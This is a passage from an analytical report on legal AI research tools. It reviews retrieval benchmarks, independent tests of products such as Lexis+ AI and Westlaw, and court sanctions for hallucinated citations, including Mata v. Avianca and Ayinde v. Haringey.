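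Legal codes use more abstract language than people use to describe events. *GreekBarRetrieval* (Beta, Chlapanis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Greek bar exam in which a pharmacist refuses medicine to a heart patient in crisis because of a personal dispute. The offence is attempted homicide by omission, so the search has to find the Penal Code's articles on attempt, homicide and omission, which are unlikely to mention pharmacies. The test covered 283 questions and 6,308 articles, and more than half the questions needed several articles. The best system found 52% of the relevant articles in its top ten results, and another found 77% in its top hundred.

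A provision may also depend on a definition in another statute. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected questions that people had sent to South Korea's fire agency. One person asked whether an open corridor counts towards the "floor area" used to decide if a floor is legally windowless. A search easily finds the fire-safety decree because it defines a windowless floor, but that decree leaves the calculation of the area to a decree under the Building Act. Following such cross-references raised the share of relevant documents in the top ten search results by one to five percentage points, to at most 55%.

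### The Luxembourg study

*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) describes a test called ClaimRAG-LAW. It covers eight systems, each combining one of two search methods, keyword or vector, with one of four language models. GPT-4 drafted the 317 questions and their reference answers, in English for the GDPR and in French for the civil code, and one legal expert checked them. Each system passed ten passages to its language model. Software then split the systems' answers into single claims and compared each claim with the passages and the reference answer.

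The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8.3%, for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, to 48.3%, for Llama 3.1 8B with vector search on the GDPR. Many of these answers were only slightly faulty. For example, 11 of GPT-5's 14 faulty answers on the civil code contained just one unsupported claim.

The study had no oracle, but the two search methods allow a rougher comparison. In this table, "facts found" is the share of the facts in the reference answer that the retrieved passages contained:

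| Model | Source | Facts found, keyword | Facts found, vector | Faulty answers, keyword | Faulty answers, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GDPR | 86% | 65% | 20.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | Civil code | 91% | 79% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | GDPR | 82% | 65% | 30.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4 | Civil code | 91% | 80% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral | GDPR | 83% | 67% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Mixtral | Civil code | 65% | 81% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
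| Llama 3.1 8B | GDPR | 83% | 66% | 29.5% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Civil code | 65% | 80% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

For three of the four models, the search method that found more facts also led to fewer faulty answers. GPT-4 was the exception, perhaps because its answers were much shorter with vector search.

In the table, keyword search on the civil code found 65% of the facts for Llama and Mixtral but 91% for the GPT models, although it should return the same passages whichever model writes the answer. The two open models apparently worked from worse passages, so the search partly explains their high error rates on the civil code.

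#### Unsupported and contradicted claims

The GDPR gives companies 72 hours, where feasible, to report a data breach to the regulator. If an answer gives the deadline as 24 hours, the text contradicts it. If the answer adds that regulators rarely fine companies for late reports, that claim is unsupported because nothing in the sources confirms it, though it may be true. A contradicted claim is usually worse because it misstates the law.

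Das and colleagues also report the share of answers that contained a contradicted claim. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, it was 16.6%, twice the 8.3%. If contradicted claims were a subset of the claims counted in the 8.3%, their rate couldn't be higher. The two rates must therefore be based on different comparisons, and 8.3% can't be the share of answers with any error.

The contradiction rates are not reliable either. Das and colleagues compared the software's labels with the expert's and found that the software had correctly labelled only one of the seven real contradictions in the GDPR sample and eight of the 24 in the civil code sample. Most of the claims it labelled as contradictions were not.

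The measure used by Das and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that the models tend to misread or over-generalise relevant passages. They count a claim as incorrect if the reference answer does not contain it, and attribute it to a passage if that passage supports it. A correct detail from the passage meets both conditions if the reference answer leaves it out. With keyword search, 47.5% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR were classed as incorrect claims from relevant passages, but many of these were probably correct.

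#### Questions written by an expert

Das and colleagues also tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert, half on the civil code and half on the GDPR. GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims in 33.8% of its civil code answers and 22.5% of its GDPR answers. GPT-4 with vector search did best, at 8.5% and 4.2%. GPT-4 had drafted the original questions from the legal texts and may have reused their wording, which would have helped keyword search. The 33.8% is therefore probably a better guide than the 8.3% from the original questions to how GPT-5 with keyword search would do on a lawyer's own questions, though neither figure describes the models of late 2026.

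The expert's set also has far more questions with false premises. One such question in the original benchmark asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. A search will still return passages about assessments, and the model has to detect that none of them mentions a registry.

GPT-5 with keyword search made no unsupported claims on the benchmark's 13 false-premise questions. On the expert's false-premise questions, it made unsupported claims in 30.8% of answers about the GDPR and 32.3% of answers about the civil code. The GDPR rate is about twice its rate on general research questions about the GDPR. The false premises made little difference for the civil code, where its rate on general questions was already 30.8%.

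### German exam cases with the right provisions supplied

*GPBam* has an oracle. Its 81 cases come from a University of Passau course that prepares students for the German state examination in public law. The model gets about 900 words of facts and must write a full legal opinion. The reference solutions average 7,080 words and cite 52 different provisions, while the facts mention only about four, so the model must find most of the law itself.

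Three open-weight language models graded each opinion from 0 to 100 against the reference solution. When given no statutes, 32 models scored between 4.8 and 76.4. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 67.1. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 43.8.

Seven open-weight models, not including the top two, then wrote the opinions again with eight kinds of search and with the oracle:

| Model | No statutes | Best of eight searches | Oracle |
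|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 30.6 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 29.8 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| Magistral Small | 23.3 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

Search added at most 4.1 points, and three of the seven models showed no statistically significant gain from any version of it. The middle column also overstates typical performance, because it shows each model's best result out of eight.

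The searches found few of the relevant provisions. With ten passages, even a perfect search could return only about 19% of the provisions in an average solution. The best result with fifty passages was 23.92%. Results were low partly because 38.7% of the cited provisions are state law, so an index of federal statutes alone could hold at most 54.2% of the cited provisions.

Vocabulary is probably a bigger obstacle. German public law relies on concepts that statutes rarely name, such as *Rücksichtnahmegebot*, a duty to consider the neighbours when building. Such terms appear in 0.39% of the statute passages and 38.5% of court decisions. Judgments can therefore be a good way to find the statute, even in a codified system. The most successful search started with headnotes, which are short summaries of judgments, and looked up the provisions listed with them.

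The oracle supplied 91% of the provisions and added 2.2 to 5.9 points, a significant improvement for six of the seven models. In a further test with three of the models, naming the provisions without their text made almost no difference, so the gain came from the text and not from the hint about which issues mattered. The slightly different instructions in the two conditions are therefore also unlikely to explain the result.

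Even with the oracle, no model's opinions cited more than 41.4% of the provisions in the reference solutions, so the models left much of the supplied law unused. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a shorter opinion with fewer citations can still reach the right result.

The small gains may understate how much the statute text helps. No human graded these opinions, and when Claude Opus 5 regraded 21 of them, it seemed to mark down invented provisions and reversed results more heavily than the three regular graders had. If the regular graders deduct too little for invented provisions, their scores understate the improvement when a model stops inventing them.

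### Reciting statutes and writing opinions

In a separate task, *GPBam* gave each model the names of 200 provisions and asked for their exact text from memory. Half were the provisions that the reference solutions cite most, and half were those that German courts cite most. The score measures how much of the official wording the model reproduces in the right order.

Models with higher recitation scores also tended to score higher on the essays without statutes. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.92 for the provisions from the solutions and 0.81 for the provisions popular with courts, where 1 would mean that both tasks put the models in the same order.

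Models that recite statutes more accurately from memory also tend to write better opinions, but this may be because stronger models are better at both tasks. An index of general ability correlates with the essay scores at 0.85, though recitation still correlates with them at 0.75 after controlling for that index. Mistral Large, for example, ranks in the lower half on general ability but recites statutes better than any other open-weight model, and its opinions beat those of many models with higher ability ratings. Longer answers also scored better (a correlation of 0.71), but it is unclear from the data whether they were more complete or the graders preferred length.

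Another possible explanation is that a model able to recite a provision was probably also trained on many judgments and articles about it. Recitation would then be a sign of wider knowledge of German law, and that knowledge would account for most of the model's advantage. The oracle results fit this explanation. If the missing text were the main problem, supplying it should have closed much of the gap between models, but DeepSeek with the right provisions was still 28 points behind Claude Opus 5 with none. This isn't conclusive, because a model may use what it learned in training more easily than text that first appears in the prompt.

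### What retrieval corrects in code-based research

Search matters most when a single passage contains the answer. Butler and Butler wrote 100 such questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using a legal guide as the document collection. The share of correct answers ranged from 74% to 94% depending on the search model, but varied by less than two percentage points when the language model changed. Both researchers work for Isaacus, which sells the search model that scored highest, but the result is plausible for questions like these, which are very different from an exam case that depends on 52 provisions.

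Stronger models also seem to use search better than the seven models tested in Passau did. In *NitiBench+*, search improved the scores of 27 of 33 models. With search, the best five scored within 0.4 points (out of 10) of what they scored when given the sections the court used.

For research based on legal codes, retrieval can largely correct wrong article numbers and misquoted text, and it can correct outdated versions if the index records version dates. It helps much less with applying the law. In the Japanese bar exam study, supplying the statutes cut expert complaints about missing or wrong statutes from 11 of 32 answers to 6 of 36. Experts complained about weak application to the facts in 10 of 32 answers without the statutes and 10 of 36 with them.

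This limit does not seem specific to civil law. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes yes-or-no questions on US state housing statutes. According to *GPBam*'s summary of the benchmark's results, searches that found more of the relevant law did not consistently lead to more correct answers.

A statute search also cannot supply a rule that exists only in judgments, such as how long a Munich landlord has to return a deposit. A tool that searches only the code would have to either report that it found nothing or give an answer without a source.

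## Independent tests of commercial legal research products

The systems in the Luxembourg and Passau tests were research prototypes, so the researchers could change the search engine or give the model the right provisions. Outside researchers can't do this with a commercial product. They can only enter a question, read the answer, open the links and infer what went wrong.

### The Stanford and Yale study

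Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale ran the first systematic test of this kind in the spring of 2024. They tested Lexis+ AI and two products from Thomson Reuters. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research searches judgments, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without access to outside documents.

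All 202 questions concerned US law. Eighty were general questions about legal rules, case holdings or bar exam problems. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because a court had overruled a case. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels. The researchers registered the questions before running them, so they couldn't pick the ones the tools were known to fail.

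*Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools* first marked whether each answer was correct, failing any answer that contained a false statement. It then checked whether the cited sources supported the correct answers. For example, "yes" is the correct answer to whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. That answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 judgment that recognised the right, but "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The study classed an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations.

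| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% | 175 |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. With 202 questions, the margin of error on each tool's hallucination rate is roughly five to seven percentage points. The gap between the Lexis and Westlaw rates is too large to be chance. Complete answers from the Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than closed-book answers from GPT-4.

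Westlaw's answers were longer, so they had more chances to contain a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's while keeping its own error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained an error instead of 21%. Westlaw's figure was 44%, so length probably explains less than half of the gap.

Three members of the team labeled the answers. A fourth labeled 48 of them without seeing the first labels and agreed on 41, which is good for questions of this kind.

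#### What the products got wrong

Magesh and colleagues print 20 of the errors in full, and none of them is an invented judgment. The closest is Westlaw's citation of a nonexistent paragraph of Bankruptcy Rule 4007. The idea for that paragraph seems to have come from a 1996 judgment.

Most of the other errors are misapplied authorities. Westlaw cited the Supreme Court's judgment in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court held. In another answer, it said a court had announced a policy on digital property that was actually announced by the defendant, the company behind the game Second Life. Lexis+ AI described Missouri's ban on unauthorised camping on state land as current law and cited *Byrd v. State*, the judgment that struck down the ban.

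These mistakes are easy to make with judgments because a judgment also contains arguments that the court rejects. German judgments do too, since the BGH normally sets out the lower court's reasoning before deciding whether it was right. Statutes don't contain rejected arguments, so there is reason to expect tools in both legal systems to misread judgments more often than statutes, even when they have found the right text.

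Westlaw's citator may have made some errors harder to notice. In many answers, the tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the text first, then added citations and left out any case red-flagged by the citator. If so, readers saw neither the case nor the flag. The researchers could not inspect the product's internal workings to confirm this.

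The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, which gave some indication of what caused the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Better retrieval would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more, while Westlaw often retrieved relevant documents but drew wrong conclusions from them.

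The tools handled false premises fairly well. Agreement with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6% of any product's hallucinations, although LLRX, which cites this study, calls it one of the most dangerous patterns. The marking of false-premise questions was lenient, since an answer that only reported finding no relevant sources counted as correct.

### The dispute over Westlaw

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not cover Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers tested the company's Ask Practical Law AI instead.

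Critics objected that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong tool to test. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that it was not intended for research in primary law, meaning statutes and judgments. In one of the paper's examples, the tool was asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. She had joined the majority, but its answer did not correct this and attributed the supposed dissent to her views on international copyright. The example came from a trial run and did not count towards the published rates. Artificial Lawyer's *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis* (2024) quotes the legal commentator Greg Lambert, who put the same question to Westlaw's tool and got the right answer.

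The objection was partly fair. A tool that searches only practice guides will lack the material for many questions, which explains most of the incomplete answers that made up 62% of its responses. That doesn't excuse its wrong answers, because a tool can decline to answer when it lacks the right material. Magesh and colleagues also point out that Thomson Reuters marketed Practical Law for general legal research.

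LexisNexis used the first version of the Stanford study as advertising. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* emphasised that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as its rival, but conceded that the researchers could not make a true head-to-head comparison.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. It hallucinated about twice as often as the product that critics had called unsuitable. According to TaxProf Blog, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, thanked the researchers. But in a post reproduced by Practice Source, he also wrote that internal tests showed accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it".

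The vendor's 90% and the study's 42% can both be true. Incomplete answers account for 25 of the 58 percentage points that Westlaw lost, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and do not offer their rates as an estimate of how often ordinary users get a bad answer. However, only the vendor knows what its customers ask, so outsiders cannot check the 90%. Lawyers also most need a reliable tool for difficult questions, where a wrong answer is harder to recognise.

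These figures are now mainly of historical interest. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test and, according to its page on *Lexis+ with Protégé*, renamed the product in February 2026. The Westlaw tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. But LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, although one brief isn't enough to estimate how often such errors occur.

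Anyone who reuses the test has to update its answer key first, because the law changes. Ask Practical Law AI answered that someone under a domestic violence restraining order can be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. This counted as an error because that circuit's court had held the federal ban unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so the answer would be right today.

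### The Vals AI comparison

Vals AI, a US firm that evaluates AI systems, ran the next large test, *VLAIR* (2025). It compared three smaller legal research products from other companies, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with a version of ChatGPT that could search the web. Large law firms supplied 200 questions on US law with reference answers, and Vals later discarded one question because it contained a mistake. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then marked each answer without knowing what or who had produced it.

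The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the legal products. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. Vals collected the answers in July 2025, more than a year ago.

The 80% is an average accuracy score. Graders gave each answer between 0 and 3 points, so 80% is an average of 2.4 points. If every imperfect answer got 0, 20% of the answers were imperfect, and if every imperfect answer got 2, 60% were. LLRX takes the 80% to mean that about one in five answers contains errors, but the average alone can't show where the share falls between 20% and 60%.

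An answer could also get two of the three points for sources while citing law that the legislature had amended or replaced. It could get one point if it mixed some of the expected sources with citations that did not support the answer. The published scores therefore don't show how many authorities were invented, misapplied or out of date, and Vals's 80% is not comparable with the Stanford study's 65% for Lexis+ AI.

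One reference answer was out of date by the time Vals collected the tools' answers in July 2025. The question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer, current in March 2025, named Colorado, Maryland and New York, but noted that Colorado's programme would end on 1 July. ChatGPT named only Maryland and New York, whose laws were still in force, though it cited an article rather than a statute.

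The AI products' results against the lawyers are less impressive than they look, because the lawyers wrote shorter answers and lost marks for leaving out points in the reference answers. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% because they barely explained the exceptions, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. On another question, about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker in California, the lawyers realised that this meant the sale of securities and scored 100%, while some of the AI products treated it as a question about real estate.

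The questions also specified where to look, for example in California primary law, which removed one of the ways a search can go wrong. Even so, scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

#### Vendors that stayed out

Vals tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and that vLex, maker of the research tool Vincent AI, withdrew. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

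LexisNexis had earlier seemed willing to take part. Vals's first report, in February 2025, covered tasks such as summarising documents. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* notes that Lexis+ AI withdrew from every task except legal research, which Vals had postponed to the later study.

Vendors' right to withdraw biases the published scores upwards, because those with poor results have the most reason to use it. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind marking limits the effect that relationship could have on the scores, but not on which products are included.

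### Statutes and judgments in Legal Research Bench

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), last updated in August, tests general language models, so it does not depend on the vendors of legal products. Each model gets the same tools, including web search and CourtListener, and up to three hours per question. The results come from 208 private questions written by practising lawyers. Each question has a list of points that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average.

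In one of the published sample questions, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulage company stops paying. The sample answer concludes that the haulage company must keep paying, because section 8.2A-407 of the Virginia Code makes a business's promise to pay under a finance lease irrevocable once it has accepted the goods. The answer cites six sections of the Virginia Code and only one judgment, from Iowa, a reliance on statute that would be familiar to a German lawyer.

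Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 90.6% of the available points, but it covered every required point in only 55.3% of its answers. Claude Fable 5 did so in 49.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.1%. Small omissions add up, as wrong citations do. If a model had a 90.6% chance of covering each point, independently of the others, it would cover all of them in about 40% of answers. Opus 5 did better because its omissions tended to fall in the same answers.

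Vals also gives pooled results for different types of question, which overlap:

| Type of question | Answers with every required point |
|---|---|
| Regulations and agency guidance | 37.8% |
| Interpreting statutes | 26.4% |
| Applying rules from case law | 25.5% |
| Whether a rule is still valid, or how it changed | 27.3% |
| Reconciling several authorities | 20.7% |
| All questions | 28.4% |

The scores for statutes and case law in *Legal Research Bench* are almost the same. In the Japanese bar exam study, where most of the models' citations came from memory, the error rate was far higher for precedents than for laws. Search may have closed much of that gap, as the exposure explanation would predict. But a count of bad citations alone could still show a difference. The *Legal Research Bench* scores also reflect missing points, and its statutory questions require case law too because they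 cover how courts have read the statute.

Every model did worse when it had to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting judgments or the laws of different states. The same difficulty arises in civil law systems. To answer the question about the tenant's deposit in Munich, a tool must combine sections 548 and 215 with a 2024 judgment.

GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and its marks matched the majority view of three human experts 87.4% of the time, slightly more often than the individual experts' marks did. The marking is therefore probably good enough to compare types of question, but the benchmark can't rank commercial products, because a product may have a better database and a citator, or may run on an older model.

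Vendors also have their own benchmarks. Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench* explains that Harvey, a legal AI company, built one from US case law problems that leading models could not solve. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how experienced attorneys reviewed Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal on 50 tasks. Both evaluations can help developers find weaknesses, but neither is independent.

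### People working with the tools

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) assessed the work people produced using a product. They asked 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan to complete six tasks, such as writing a legal memo, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks with vLex's Vincent AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no legal database, and two without AI. The researchers assigned the tools at random.

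Vincent and o1-preview both improved the quality of students' work on four of the six tasks. The gains were 8% to 15% with Vincent and 10% to 28% with o1-preview, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the paper. The work improved mostly in clarity and organisation, and the evidence that it became more accurate was mixed. Students also finished five of the six tasks faster.

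The researchers found 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent, 4 in the work done without AI and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. In *Ready for Primetime* (2025), vLex advertised that Vincent, its tool, hallucinated even less than the students. One more hallucination in the Vincent work would have erased that difference. The gap between Vincent and o1-preview is stronger evidence of a real difference, but a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the two tools were equally error-prone.

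If all the students finished, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, so even the 11 errors are few compared with the Stanford rates. That doesn't prove Vincent was safer than Lexis+ AI, because the students could correct Vincent's mistakes before handing in their work, and some tasks, such as drafting a non-disclosure agreement, need few citations.

Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and vLex provided free access but no money. The trial tested versions from 2024, so it is better evidence about the value of search and human review than about either company's current product.

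In February 2025, three practising law librarians compared Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI on three research problems for a meeting of the Southern California Association of Law Libraries. All three tools handled basic questions competently but with occasional inconsistencies, according to LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025). The vLex executive Ed Walters told Artificial Lawyer, in *vLex Does Well At 'AI Smackdown'* (2025), that the panel had found one tool deeper and more transparent than the others, and that Vincent had done very well. Three problems can show how the tools differ in use but are far too few to estimate an error rate.

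### Testing products for civil law countries

All of these tests used US law, and the error rates from Germany, Luxembourg and Thailand don't describe a subscription product such as Beck-Noxtua.

Commercial legal research products are difficult to test, partly because publishers restrict access. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit automated queries, so the Stanford team pasted in each question by hand, which is one reason it used only 202. Publishers elsewhere can impose similar terms or refuse access, as Thomson Reuters did at first. Large law firms can test a product privately, but this doesn't always produce useful figures. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the American firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one without developing hard metrics, because checking the answers took so much work.

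The cost of testing is also harder to justify in a small market. A test on Swiss or Luxembourg law needs its own questions, reference answers and lawyers to do the marking, just as an American one does, but far fewer customers would benefit from the results.

Commentaries held in proprietary databases would make German answers harder to grade. Vals removed links to such databases so that graders could not tell which product had written an answer, but kept links to public sources. A German answer might then have no working link for its claim about the prevailing opinion. Graders would need their own access to the commentaries, including those of competing publishers.

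For a lawyer in Munich, the American tests are decent evidence that a product can link to a real judgment and still misread it. The percentages are much less useful, because many of the Stanford questions were about holdings, overruled cases and disagreements between courts, and the Vals scores combine all kinds of source error in a single mark. Neither study reports how often a tool cites the wrong paragraph of a statute or an outdated version.

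A German test could start with questions like the one about the tenant's deposit. Graders would check separately whether the answer cites the right versions of sections 548 and 215, whether the 2024 judgment supports the set-off, and whether a cited commentary contains the view the tool attributes to it. With enough such questions, the results would show whether a product makes more mistakes with the code, the judgments or the commentary.

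## Court sanctions for false citations in common law and civil law countries

Product tests measure what a tool writes, whereas court decisions show which false citations the filer failed to catch. The largest collection of such decisions is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database run by the French legal scholar Damien Charlotin. The database normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but it also includes some in which a party's use of AI remained unproven.

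The database had 2,334 entries on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The latest full breakdown by country is from 12 October, when Vaquill (2026), a company that sells American legal data, counted 2,184 entries. The United States had 1,492 of them, or 68%, and dozens of other countries had the other 692. A separate British list had reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October, according to its compiler in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

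Demir found 2,203 entries in Charlotin's database on 19 October, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. The number of cases per quarter may have stopped growing, though. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November, a pace that would bring the fourth quarter to about 200. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. Part of it is probably due to delay, since he can add a decision only after someone has found it.

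### Invented judgments and invented legislation

Charlotin codes each entry by type of error, and one entry can have several codes. In 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters Demir counted, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

A run of 50 decisions that Charlotin lists for 9 to 23 January 2026 gives a better idea of how judgments compare with legislation:

| Error | Decisions |
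|---|---|
| Invented judgment | 47 |
| Real judgment misrepresented | 16 |
| False quotation from a judgment | 10 |
| Overruled judgment | 2 |
| Legislation or other legal norm misrepresented | 1 |
| Invented legislation or other legal norm | 0 |

Invented legislation does appear elsewhere in the database. Charlotin lists a Hawaii filing from October 2025 with an invented judgment and an invented legal norm, and an Australian family case from December 2025 with an invented norm and a misrepresented one but no false judgment. In England and Wales, journalists found at least 25 AI-related cases in judgments from 2026, some of which involved non-existent statutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Invented legislation is still rare compared with invented judgments.

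The contrast agrees with the tests in which models invented judgments more often than statutes. But it exaggerates the difference, because 44 of the 50 January decisions are American and because judges notice invented cases more easily than wrong section numbers. A judge who searches for a made-up case and finds nothing has good reason to suspect AI. A wrong section number looks like a typo, and the judge can read the right section without mentioning the error.

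The same bias affects counts of misapplied authorities. In the Colombian test, misapplied norms far outnumbered invented ones, but in the January decisions invented judgments outnumber misrepresented ones by three to one. The most likely reason is that courts catch most invented authorities but miss most misapplied ones, though different models and tasks may explain part of the difference.

### Why the counts are not error rates

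Calculating an error rate would require the number of filings that lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, including the ones nobody challenged, and no one has that number. Comparing countries is harder still, partly because their courts can publish different shares of their decisions. Suppose American and German courts each wrote 1,000 decisions about false citations. If American courts published half of theirs and German courts published 2.3%, the average share that Keuchen gives for Germany, a search that found every published decision would return 500 American decisions and 23 German ones.

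Charlotin's search is also imperfect. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and he told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible in the United States. At least nine of the 44 American decisions in the January list came from a single contributor. Searches may also miss German or Japanese decisions in which the judge writes only that a source does not exist, without using a word for AI or hallucination.

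Lack of AI use is unlikely to explain the low numbers in civil law countries. Morgan Lewis' *The risks of hallucinations and misuse of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of legal professionals in 11 countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, in which over 90% of respondents used at least one AI tool. People who answer a survey about technology may use more of it than their colleagues, but the gap in recorded cases is far too large for that to matter much.

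Finally, a country can have few entries because it keeps people without lawyers out of its higher courts, however often its lawyers cite invented cases. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people without a lawyer and 587 for lawyers. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. In Germany, parties must have a lawyer in most civil cases above the local courts, so many of the people behind most of the American entries could not file in those courts themselves.

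Among American lawyers, most recorded errors come from small practices. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 cases up to October 2025 involving 129 firms and public offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Most American law firms are small, so these figures don't prove that small firms are more careless. Large firms also have more people to catch an error before filing.

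### From Mata to Ayinde

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, made false citations by AI widely known. Two lawyers opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim cited at least six judgments that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also written.

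The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The main legal basis was Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The court found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they had avoided learning the truth and then misled the court.

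The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v. Haringey*, which the High Court decided together with another case in June 2025. A homeless man had challenged a London council's refusal to house him while it reviewed his case. The council's lawyers could not find five of the judgments cited in his barrister's written grounds and asked for copies, but his side dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors".

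The grounds also misstated section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 as requiring the council to house him during the review, when it only gave the council power to do so. The five invented cases made the news, but this error might have been more dangerous because the section exists and deals with exactly this subject.

A judge first ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. He used the "wasted costs" power in section 51 of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which lets courts make lawyers pay for costs they cause by improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. The High Court then considered the case under its inherent power to enforce the duties lawyers owe it. It held that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but chose not to start contempt proceedings. It referred her and the solicitor to their regulators. She had denied using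 AI to draft the grounds, but the court did not accept her denial.

In the companion case, *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank*, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist, and one of the false citations named the judge hearing the case. The client had done the research himself and his solicitor had relied on it. Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* draws from these cases the practical rule that an authority must both exist and say what the lawyer claims.

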